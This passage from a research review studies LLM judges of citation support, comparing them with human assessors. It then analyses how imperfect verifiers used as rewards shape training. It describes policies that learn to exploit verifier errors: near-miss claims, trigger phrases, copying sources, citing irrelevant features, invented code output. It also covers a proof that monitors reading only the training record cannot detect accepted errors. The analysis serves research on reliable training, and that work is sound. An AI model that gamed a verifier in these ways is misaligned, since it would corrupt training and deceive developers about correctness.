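*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, between GPT-4o and trained assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which supports the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) evaluations. It covered answers from 45 systems to 36 queries. These cited answers ran from a few sentences to a few paragraphs, so they are simpler than full research reports. GPT-4o and the assessors both judged whether a cited passage fully supported, partially supported or did not support a sentence.

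For 22 queries, the assessors labeled support from scratch, while for the other 14 they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published counts, treating partial support as unsupported and the assessors' labels as correct.

| | From scratch | GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sentence and passage | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label out of three | 56% | 72% |
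| Same label out of two | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-4o's wrong acceptance rate | 27% | 21% |
| GPT-4o's wrong rejection rate | 26% | 14% |

Seeing GPT-4o's label probably made the assessors more likely to agree with it, so the second column is weaker evidence of real agreement. The two conditions also used different queries, which may explain part of the rise.

GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors overall. When the assessors worked from scratch, it gave the higher level of support in about 70% of the disagreements. It found no support in 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors. But much of this leniency was in choosing partial support over none, and a two-way label combines those two levels. The two-way error rates are nearly equal.

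Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch. Among the pairs that the assessors had also judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% and with the assessor on 31%. Across all 537 pairs, the new judge was often more generous than GPT-4o, finding full support in half of them, whereas GPT-4o had labeled about half as partial support.

Some assessors overlooked plain statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. For example, one passage gave the ages of Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as 19 and called their romance age-appropriate, but the assessor found no support for a sentence that repeated this. Assessors also sometimes accepted a sentence that the passage did not support, perhaps because they already knew the subject.

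One person did the recheck and looked only at disagreements, so it could not reveal mistakes that GPT-4o and the assessors shared. It still suggests caution about the leniency that Hwang and colleagues found, because they report no second reading of the disputed claims and no agreement rate between their researchers. In some of the 21 cases, the researcher may have missed the support.

Although GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed over individual sentences, they ranked the 45 systems in a similar order, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.79.

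### Audits without lenient judges

In other audits, the judge was at least as strict as the human annotators. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the study of medical claims and quotations, two annotators agreed with the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 91.4% and 88.6% of 70 pairs. In all 14 disagreements, the annotator rated the support higher than the judge did, so neither annotator downgraded any of the 30 claims that the judge had rated fully supported.

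*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models. One annotator labeled 101 claims and found 46 unsupported. Gemini 3 Flash flagged all 46 and GPT-5.2 flagged 45, with three to five false alarms among the 55 supported claims. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient and missed seven.

### Legal answers and multi-agent reports

GANDR, the legal question-answering system from Qian and colleagues, drafts an answer and then audits each claim against its cited passage. Two law-trained annotators, who did not see the audit's verdicts, agreed on 131 of 148 claims (kappa 0.85). The researchers scored the audit on those 131 and counted a claim as a problem if its support was partial or absent, or if it cited the wrong passage. Four in five of the claims the audit flagged were problems (precision 0.80), and it flagged seven in eight of the problem claims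 (recall 0.875).

The annotators were collaborators on the project, which may have influenced their labels. They also judged the claims as GANDR had split them, so they could not notice anything lost in the splitting.

The recall figure depends heavily on how the researchers chose the sample. To get enough of the rarer verdicts, they took 37 claims for each of GANDR's four verdicts, three of which mean that something is wrong. The published rates imply these counts for the 131 claims:

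| Annotators' label | GANDR flagged | GANDR accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 77 | 11 |
| No problem | 19 | 24 |

Of the 35 claims that GANDR accepted, 11 (31%) had a problem. That hardly affects recall here because the sample contains so few accepted claims, but it would matter in ordinary use. Suppose GANDR accepted 800 of 1,000 claims, and the share with problems stayed the same among both the accepted claims and the rest. It would catch about 160 problems and miss about 250, a recall of 39%. A rate based on 35 claims is rough, but the example shows that the published recall can't be carried over to ordinary output.

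*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines which agent introduced each mistake in reports from AI-Q, an open-source system by Nvidia. In AI-Q, several agents search and take notes, and an orchestrator agent writes the report. The method uses GPT-5 mini to compare a sentence with the material received by the agent that wrote it, and gives the sentence one of six labels, including invented content, a missing citation and an incomplete set of citations.

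The researchers tested the method against labels from four graduate students who had experience with research agents. Two students labeled each of 50 sentences, and a third settled disagreements. The students saw the sentence and the agent's inputs, and the task description doesn't list the method's label among the things they saw. Their first labels agreed with a kappa of 0.71. The method matched the settled labels on 76% of sentences (kappa 0.62) and identified the same supporting passages as the students for 75% of the relevant sentences. Because the match rate combines all six labels, it doesn't show whether the method was too lenient or too strict.

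### Agreement on which claims to flag

A high match rate can also hide disagreement about the claims that matter most. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* reports a test of three verifiers on 300 cited sentences from research agents such as OpenScholar and PaperQA2. The verifiers were AttrScore (the small model from Yue and colleagues), an NLI model based on DeBERTa, and GPT-4o. Nobody labeled the sentences by hand, so the test compares the verifiers only with each other.

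AttrScore and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 92.3% of the 300 sentences. But AttrScore flagged 13 sentences and GPT-4o flagged 20, and only five sentences were flagged by both. If they had flagged the same numbers of sentences at random, they would still have agreed on about 90%, because most sentences would have been flagged by neither.

A more useful measure is agreement on one label at a time. It divides twice the number of sentences that both verifiers gave the label by the total number of times they used it:

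- Flagged: 2 × 5 / (13 + 20) = 0.30
- Supported: 2 × 272 / (287 + 280) = 0.96

The counts in the next table follow from the published rates.

| Pair of verifiers | Flagged by each | Flagged by both | Same verdict | Agreement on supported | Agreement on flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 92.3% | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 84.0% | 0.91 | 0.27 |
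| DeBERTa and GPT-4o | 53 and 20 | 11 | 83.0% | 0.90 | 0.30 |

AttrScore and DeBERTa had low agreement on flagged sentences largely because DeBERTa is stricter. DeBERTa flagged nine of AttrScore's 13 sentences and 44 others. Even if it had flagged all 13, agreement would have been only 0.39. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of sentences and could have reached 0.79, so their agreement of 0.30 means that they mostly flagged different sentences. Because the lists are short, the 95% interval for the 0.30 is wide, from 0.08 to 0.50.

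Five verifiers classified about 3% to 18% of the citations in the same agents' output as unsupported. The higher figures probably include many wrong rejections. On 208 human-labeled pairs from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, DeBERTa accepted only 25% of the supported claims. AttrScore accepted 90% of them but also accepted 46% of the unsupported ones.

### Results from a lightly checked judge

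The choice of verifier can thus change a measured rate severalfold, so a benchmark that relies on one judge needs a documented human check. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at PricewaterhouseCoopers had 14 models write reports from web searches and used an LLM judge to score the citations. Depending on the model, between 24% and 77% of citations passed the judge's "Fact Check". The researchers calibrated the judge through a manual review of 50 to 100 of its judgments, so the reviewers could already see the verdicts they were checking. The paper does not report an agreement rate or identify the reviewers.

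The scoring rules also tend to lower the results. Uncertain cases count as failures, and the judge compares a sentence with one source at a time, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against both. GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, which Onweller and colleagues attribute to information overload. But longer searches may also lead to more sentences that combine sources, so the scoring rules could explain part of the fall, and there are no separate error rates for the judge at each search depth to check this against.

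*Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a fuller check of its judge, GPT-4o mini. Three annotators labeled 200 samples for each of five kinds of judgment about citations. Kappa between the judge and the annotators' majority vote ranged from 0.79 to 0.88.

### Why the audits disagree

Some of the differences come from how the labels are defined. The researchers in the ScholarQA-CS2 audit required support for every aspect of a claim, while Hirsch and colleagues told their judge to count support for "most information in the statement" as full support. That judge would accept many claims that the ScholarQA-CS2 researchers would reject, even if both read the evidence in the same way. The number of labels also matters. With four labels, GANDR's verdict matched the annotators' on only 46% of claims, but the counts above give 77% agreement on the simpler question of whether there was a problem.

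The evidence shown to annotators also differed. At TREC, they judged each sentence against only the first passage it cited, so a sentence that needed two passages could be rated partially supported at best. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) used the same rule the following year, with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge.

The AI-Q audit checked claims against the orchestrator's input, not the cited web page. The method labeled one sentence about Japanese consumers and food safety as a hallucination because parts of it were missing from that input. The cited page does discuss some of those parts, so checking against it might have produced a different label. The medical annotators had only a short quotation to read for each claim, which left little to overlook and may help explain their high agreement with the judge.

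Sampling also affects the results of audits other than GANDR's. The multimodal search audit balanced its samples by Gemini 3 Flash's verdict, so Gemini had accepted only about 50 of the second annotator's 101 claims. None of those was unsupported, but the true share of unsupported claims among those Gemini accepts could still be about 6%. AtomCite's annotators, like the person who rechecked the TREC labels, saw only disputed claims.

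A verifier's accuracy also depends on how hard the unsupported claims are to detect. The scientific synthesis study set AttrScore's threshold to catch 90% of claims paired with a wrong passage from the same paper. At that threshold, AttrScore caught only 37% of 71 unsupported SciFact claims, whose sources were on the right topic. A threshold that caught 90% of the SciFact claims would have flagged about 46% of the citations in the agents' output.

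GPT-4o's results show that a verifier can appear much stricter in one evaluation than in another. Compared with the TREC assessors who worked from scratch, it wrongly accepted 27% of unsupported sentences and wrongly rejected 26% of supported ones. On SciFact, in a different setup, it wrongly accepted 8% and wrongly rejected 54%. The leniency in the ScholarQA-CS2 audit is therefore best read as a result for Gemini 2.5 Flash with one prompt and one set of reports.

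## The arithmetic of using an imperfect verifier as a reward

When a verifier's verdicts are the reward, a wrong verdict changes what the policy learns, in addition to distorting a statistic as it would if people used the verifier only to measure a system. If the errors are random, their effect can be calculated from the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates.

### Signal strength

Take the simple reward described earlier, the share of a report's claims that the verifier accepts, and let s be the share of claims that are supported. With a and r again as the wrong acceptance and wrong rejection rates, the verifier accepts a share 1 − r of the supported claims and a share a of the others, so

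expected reward = (1 − r)s + a(1 − s) = a + (1 − a − r)s = a + Js

A verifier accepts a fraction *a* of unsupported claims and rejects a fraction *r* of supported ones. If the reward is the fraction of a report's claims that the verifier accepts, a report with no supported claims earns *a* on average, and a fully supported one earns 1 − *r*. The difference, *J* = 1 − *r* − *a*, measures how well the verifier discriminates between supported and unsupported claims. If each accepted claim instead counts as one point, replacing an unsupported claim with a supported one gains *J* points on average, compared with one point under a perfect verifier.

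Model A, one of the decision models that Hobbs and Hinson ran alone on LLM-AggreFact, accepted 89.1% of supported claims and 33.4% of unsupported ones. Its J was 0.891 − 0.334 = 0.557, a little over half the signal of a perfect verifier. On ExpertQA the rates were 70.1% and 48.7%, so J was 0.214. On REVEAL, its best dataset, J was 0.76.

### Two reports with 20 claims each

An average gain of 0.557 points is small compared with the random variation in a report's score. For example, one report might have 20 supported claims, and another 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim. If the verifier's errors are independent, a claim accepted with probability k adds k to the expected score and k(1 − k) to the score's variance. A supported claim therefore adds 0.891 × 0.109 = 0.0971 to the variance, and an unsupported one adds 0.334 × 0.666 = 0.2224.

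| | Fully supported report | Report with one unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number accepted | 20 × 0.891 = 17.82 | 19 × 0.891 + 0.334 = 17.26 |
| Variance | 20 × 0.0971 = 1.94 | 19 × 0.0971 + 0.2224 = 2.07 |

The expected difference in score is 0.557, with a standard deviation of √(1.94 + 2.07) = 2.00. The expected difference is therefore only 0.28 standard deviations above zero, and the normal approximation gives the better report a 61% chance of scoring higher, with ties split evenly. An exact calculation gives about the same result, with the better report scoring higher 51% of the time, tying 19% and scoring lower 29%. With the ExpertQA rates, the better report's chance falls to 53%.

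Training can still work with such a weak signal because it averages over many comparisons. Over about 35 pairs of reports like these, the better kind would have a 95% probability of getting the higher average score. With the ExpertQA rates, reaching that probability would take about 500 pairs.

The comparison is easier when the verifier makes the same errors on both reports. If the reports are identical except for one claim, and the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, its errors on the other 19 claims cancel. The better report's chance of winning then rises to (1 + J)/2, or 78%, which is the verifier's balanced accuracy.

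### Requiring every claim to pass

A stricter reward gives 1 if every claim passes and 0 otherwise. With model A's average rates, a report with 20 supported claims passes with probability 0.891²⁰, or 9.9%. If one of the 20 claims is unsupported, the probability is 0.891¹⁹ × 0.334, or 3.7%. The fully supported report is 2.7 times as likely to pass, but most reports of both kinds get a reward of 0. With the ExpertQA rates, a fully supported report passes about once in 1,200 attempts.

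This wastes much of the training, because many algorithms compare several answers to the same prompt and learn nothing if all the answers get the same reward. In a group of four perfect reports and four with one unsupported claim each, the verifier would reject all eight reports 56.5% of the time.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes an all-or-nothing reward like this one and argues that it gives a cleaner signal than a graded score. Its verifier checks the whole response for contradictions with the retrieved documents, making one judgment instead of 20. The 9.9% therefore does not apply, but how often the verifier wrongly rejects long responses matters in the same way.

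### The boundary at J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, developed a fuller theory of random errors for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). This algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt and converts each reward to an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. In the theory, each answer is either right or wrong and gets one verdict, which is simpler than a report with 20 claims. Right answers get an average reward of 1 − r and wrong ones get a, so the gap between them is J = 1 − r − a. Subtracting the group mean doesn't change this gap, but dividing by the standard deviation σ makes it J/σ. If the verifier accepts a share q of all answers, σ = √(q(1 − q)).

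When 80% of answers are right, the gap is 1/0.40 = 2.5 for a perfect verifier, 0.557/0.415 = 1.34 for model A's average rates, and 0.214/0.474 = 0.45 for its ExpertQA rates. The policy would therefore improve about 54% as fast as with a perfect verifier at model A's average rates, and about 18% as fast at its ExpertQA rates.

For the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, Rad and colleagues describe the share of wrong answers, b, by

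db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out. If J is 0, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often and training has no direction. If J is below 0, wrong answers take over. The researchers summarize the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", because random errors slow training without changing where it ends. At J = 0.5, it takes roughly twice as many steps.

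Two verifiers with the same J can lead to different learning speeds, because σ depends on which errors they make. For example, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers and one that rejects 70% of right answers both have J = 0.3 if they make no other errors. When only 10% of answers are right, the gap J/σ is 0.68 for the first and 1.76 for the second, so wrong acceptances slow learning more. When 90% are right, the two values swap. Much of the theory's evidence comes from programming tasks that the policy usually fails, whereas most cited claims are supported from the start. In the theory, wrong rejections also slow the last stage of learning, where the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t².

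The "rate, not fate" result assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty, a common addition that keeps the policy close to its starting version. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with this penalty, random errors reduce final accuracy as well as training speed. For a policy that starts with half its answers right and a penalty weight of 2, their formula gives a final accuracy of 76% with a perfect verifier, 65% with model A's average rates and 55% with its ExpertQA rates. That weight is very heavy, and at 0.1 all three are above 99%, so the proof alone does not predict a noticeable loss when the penalty is weak. A limited training budget can matter more, and in the tests of *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, the gap persisted despite much more computation.

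### Correcting for known error rates

If a and r are known, a simple formula makes the average reward right again. With the verdict written as 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected,

corrected reward = (verdict − a) / (1 − a − r)

With model A's average rates, an accepted claim gets a reward of 1.196 and a rejected one gets −0.600. A supported claim then gets 0.891 × 1.196 − 0.109 × 0.600 = 1 on average, and an unsupported one gets 0.334 × 1.196 − 0.666 × 0.600 = 0, as with a perfect verifier.

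The correction rescales the number of accepted claims without adding information about any particular claim, so the better of the two 20-claim reports still scores higher only 61% of the time. In GRPO, correcting the raw rewards has no effect, because GRPO then subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which undoes any such rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that perfect verdicts would have had, or use Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division. In Dr. GRPO, random errors multiply the average update from the reward by exactly J. If J is the same for every prompt, the correction amounts to a higher learning rate for the reward and makes any KL penalty relatively weaker.

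*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed two corrections. The "backward" one needs both error rates. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, the "forward" one needs only the wrong rejection rate, which Cai, Wang and colleagues estimate during training by sending about 10% of rejections to a second verifier.

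One rate can be enough because training needs the direction of the update more than its size. Suppose each accepted claim gets a weight of r and each rejected one r − 1. The average weight is

- (1 − r)r + r(r − 1) = 0 for a supported claim
- ar + (1 − a)(r − 1) = −J for an unsupported claim

Supported claims therefore come out ahead by J whatever the value of a, provided that J is positive.

These methods assume that errors depend only on whether the claim is supported, that J is above 0, and that the estimated rates hold for the policy's current outputs. Estimating the rates also takes many labels. For 95% confidence that the estimate of J is within 10% of its true value, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula requires about 2,800 supported and 2,800 unsupported claims at J = 0.557, and about 19,000 of each at J = 0.214. The formula is conservative. An ordinary normal approximation gives about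 400 and 3,900 of each, respectively, but the ExpertQA test set has only 731 unsupported claims.

### Systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. The probability of a systematic error also depends on something else in the question or answer, such as a keyword or a format. The policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

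Attribution verifiers' errors are partly systematic, since they wrongly accept a claim more often when it shares much of its source's wording. An average J can hide this. Suppose nine in ten unsupported claims are plain inventions, which the verifier accepts 26.6% of the time. The tenth is a near miss, such as a repair bill reported as a construction cost, and the verifier accepts 95% of these. The average wrong acceptance rate is 0.9 × 26.6% + 0.1 × 95% = 33.4%, the same as model A's. But the average reward is 0.95 for a near miss and 0.891 for a supported claim, so replacing a near miss with a supported claim lowers the policy's reward by 0.059 points on average.

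The average wrong acceptance rate can be much lower without changing this result. If near misses were one in a hundred unsupported claims and the verifier accepted 1% of the rest, that rate would be about 2%, and near misses would still get a higher reward than supported claims. Correcting the reward for the average rates doesn't fix this. With the 33.4% rate, the corrected reward is 1.11 for a near miss and 1.00 for a supported claim.

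Averages can hide such patterns in real verifiers too. The test suite in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) had a positive J overall, but nearly half of the reward it gave in error went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks.

### Copying and saying less

Wrong rejections can also push a policy in an unwanted direction. The reasoning below is inference from the arithmetic, not a result from training with attribution verifiers.

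Suppose a verifier accepts 98% of claims copied from the source and 80% of fair paraphrases. A copied claim then scores 0.18 points more on average than an equally supported paraphrase, about a third of the gain from replacing an unsupported claim with a supported one under model A. This pressure to copy remains after the policy has stopped making unsupported claims. In a group of eight perfect reports, a perfect verifier would give every report the same score, and GRPO would leave the policy unchanged. A verifier that wrongly rejects some paraphrases gives the reports different scores, and GRPO magnifies the differences when it divides by the standard deviation. The reports with the most copying would tend to have the highest advantages.

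Egashira and colleagues saw a related effect in arithmetic training, where a policy learned to answer in Chinese because the verifier rejected every answer in English. But a policy becoming repetitive does not prove verifier error, because in Rad and colleagues' theory, GRPO concentrates on whichever right answer was most common at the start, even when the verifier is perfect.

The pressure to say less depends on how the reward combines the verdicts. If every claim must pass, a perfect report passes 9.9% of the time with 20 claims, 32% with ten and 56% with five, so the policy can raise its reward by leaving out true and useful statements. If the reward is the share of claims accepted, the policy gains by dropping any claim less likely to pass than the rest, including hard inferences and summaries that draw on several passages.

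A reward that only counts accepted claims has the opposite problem, because each added invented claim earns *a* points on average. A penalty for every rejected claim prevents this only if it is larger than *a*/(1 − *a*). That threshold is 0.50 points at model A's average rate, 0.95 on ExpertQA and 1.72 on AggreFact-CNN, where model A accepted 63.2% of unsupported summaries. With a one-point penalty, adding invented claims would lower the expected reward on ExpertQA but still raise it on text like AggreFact-CNN.

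### Error rates that change during training

Training changes the text the verifier judges, removing the easily caught errors first. In a simple model of this effect, the policy starts with 80% supported claims, 18% plain inventions and 2% near misses, which the verifier accepts at the rates given earlier (89.1%, 26.6% and 95%, respectively). Each round keeps only the accepted claims, and the policy then produces the three kinds in their new proportions.

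| Round | Supported | Plain inventions | Near misses | Share accepted | Wrong acceptance rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% | 78.0% | 33.4% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 91.4% | 6.1% | 2.4% | 85.4% | 46.0% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 96.6% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 89.3% | 94.0% | −0.05 |
| 20 | 91.7% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 89.6% | 95.0% | −0.06 |
| 50 | 61.8% | 0.0% | 38.2% | 91.4% | 95.0% | −0.06 |
| 100 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 93.8% | 94.6% | 95.0% | −0.06 |

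The verifier never changes, but its J falls from 0.56 to below zero because nearly all the remaining unsupported claims are of the kind it accepts. The share of supported claims first rises to almost 97%, then falls while the reward keeps rising. Real training won't follow these figures, since a policy may rarely produce near misses, or training may stop before they spread. The example shows that the "rate, not fate" rule holds only while J is above zero, and a positive J before training doesn't guarantee that it will stay positive.

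Changing the model that writes the answers can have a similar effect. In a survey, Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhou and colleagues on a verifier that judged answers without a reference solution. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them became stronger. Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than measuring the change during training, and Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that verifiers with a reference solution show the same decline.

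### Why the reward cannot reveal the problem

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the condition under which reward rises while correctness falls. This happens when a higher share of wrong answers among those accepted reduces correctness by more than the higher acceptance rate increases it. For example, suppose a verifier accepts 80% of answers and 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, so 76% of all answers are both accepted and right. If acceptance rises to 84% but 12% of the accepted answers are wrong, that figure drops to 73.9%.

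They identify two causes of such a shift. First, errors that the verifier accepts contribute to the update in proportion to how common they are, so they tend to reinforce themselves. Second, a change that makes right answers more likely may increase the likelihood of accepted errors even more. With citations, for example, learning to reuse the source's terms could increase the number of supported claims but increase the number of near misses more. The second effect can also limit accepted errors instead.

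Moya and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the training record can reliably detect accepted errors if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. With the same policy and verifier, the prompts, answers, verdicts and updates can have the same probabilities whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell the two cases apart. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing right answers.

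The proof allows any accepted answer to be wrong and excludes outside information about the task. A developer usually has some of that information, since someone who reads the reports and their sources can notice the near misses. The researchers propose auditing some accepted answers for correctness and using those labels to correct the update. They show that this can reduce accepted errors and increase right answers at the same time, if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pull towards errors. Their analysis assumes a verifier that never rejects a right answer, which no attribution verifier in the tests achieves.

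## Training experiments with verifiers known to err

In theory, random verifier errors slow training, while a policy can exploit errors it learns to trigger. Several groups have tested this by training language models with rewards from a flawed verifier and scoring their outputs with a more reliable check. Most used programming or arithmetic tasks, where a program can check the answers.

### Random errors

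The most reassuring results come from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B, an open model, on 374 short Python problems. Each problem has three tests, and a program's reward is essentially the share it passes. To imitate an unreliable verifier, they reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of answers. They compared these runs with runs that used correct results, scoring both on 90 other problems.

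The model scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 late in training with correct results. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the late score by less than 0.01, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 0.02. Reversing 40% or more lowered it substantially. These estimates are rough, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

Reversing a share p of the verdicts gives J = 1 − 2p. Model A's average J of 0.557 on LLM-AggreFact corresponds to reversing about 22% of verdicts, and its J of 0.214 on ExpertQA corresponds to reversing about 39%. If attribution errors were like these reversals, model A would be a usable reward on most material but a poor one on ExpertQA.

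But reversing whole groups is a mild form of noise, because every other group stays intact. An attribution verifier is more likely to misjudge single claims, which is closer to reversing single test results. In a group of eight programs with three tests each, a 10% error rate would leave at least one of the 24 results wrong 92% of the time. In the experiment, reversing whole groups cut the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing 10% of single results cut it to 0.854, though only two runs reversed single results.

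Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether a program would pass them. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognized over 90% of the passing programs, so a low wrong rejection rate was not enough to prevent this decline. The researchers did only one training run with each judge.

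### Errors that a policy can trigger

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with an exact verifier and added one kind of error at a time. The table gives the percentage of right answers on new sums after 500 training steps.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
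| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in the most common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing a stock opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing a programming term | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points but lowered OLMo's by up to 13.5, so they can be harmful in a run of fixed length. When the verifier rejected the most common format, the final score hardly changed, because the models learned to avoid that format.

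Wrong acceptances that depended on the content of the answer did far more harm. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. All the answers in a group then got the same reward, and learning stalled. The two trigger words had different effects because a stock opening can come before a correct calculation, but the programming term led the models to write code and invent its output.

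To test this explanation, the researchers ran 51 more experiments, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Phrases that were common at first and tended to occur in worse-than-average answers led to collapse. Common phrases that tended to occur in better answers led to a plateau below the exact verifier's result. Rare phrases that tended to occur in worse answers mostly died out and did no harm.

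The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much its errors harmed training. The researchers halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing them on only one side of the right value. The verifier initially accepted wrong answers at a lower rate, but the final result was worse, apparently because the policy had learned to aim too high or too low.

### Errors in an existing test suite

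These arithmetic errors were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tests the effect of existing errors in a widely used set of programming tests. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps, with five runs per condition. One condition used the original tests, about three per problem, as the reward. The control used about 105 newer tests per problem. The preregistered plan set the largest acceptable loss on new problems at 1.5 percentage points.

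The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the newer tests. On new problems, the control was only 0.20 points better, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones made up about 15% of the rewarded answers throughout training. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have preserved them without teaching the model to exploit the tests further. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

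This is good evidence that a verifier's ordinary mistakes need not lead to exploits, but weaker evidence about how much harm those mistakes can do. Both conditions improved the model by less than three points on new problems, so there was little improvement for bad rewards to reduce. The models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

### Rewards for citing the right reasons

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) came closer to citation checking by scoring a model's stated reasons as well as its answer. They trained Qwen3-4B to explain why an access rule had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, and the explanation had to cite the ones that settled the decision. A program can identify these features exactly, so the true score could penalize both missing and irrelevant features.

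Before training, the researchers measured how often each of several verifiers preferred the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. They then trained the model for 150 steps on each verifier.

| Verifier used in training | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| LLM judge | 9.0% | 0.865 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 4.3% | 0.821 |
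| Checks only the decision | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| Checks only for missing features | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 14.3% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 20.8% | 0.667 and 0.639 |

(The true score before training was 0.731. Two scores mean two runs. The judge's 9.0% comes from a different set of test cases.)

The sufficiency verifier never penalized an irrelevant feature, so the policy learned to cite more of them. In one run, the average number of features cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The verifier that checked only for missing features also led the policy to cite more irrelevant ones. The verifier that checked only the decision gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps, because the model nearly always got the decision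 right.

The LLM judge did no measurable harm, though this was a single run. Its scores were slightly inaccurate, but it usually ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on the ranking.

Random misreading did about as much damage as the exploited verifiers once it reached 15% per feature. At that rate, about 80% of explanations with ten features contain at least one misreading. Errors accumulate in the same way across a report with 20 claims.

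Verifiers that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low, for the same amount of misranking. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The damage from the sufficiency verifier was 0.218 in the original experiment and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten repetitions with other models and settings. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference.

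### How accepted errors spread

Moya and colleagues tested their theory that accepted errors can reinforce themselves. They trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. The model first learned from examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but passed the verifier, and 40% were wrong and failed it.

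After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer and used the true labels to correct the updates, 97.2% were correct. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct.

The task was designed to make this failure likely, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur in practice. In a simpler simulation, correctness kept improving when errors initially made up 10% of accepted answers. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

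An error can also spread from one prompt to another, because a policy uses the same weights for all of them. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this with a tiny model that multiplied single digits. Their verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each of 64 prompts. The researchers varied only how many prompts shared a wrong answer, so the verifier's error rate on a fixed set of answers did not change.

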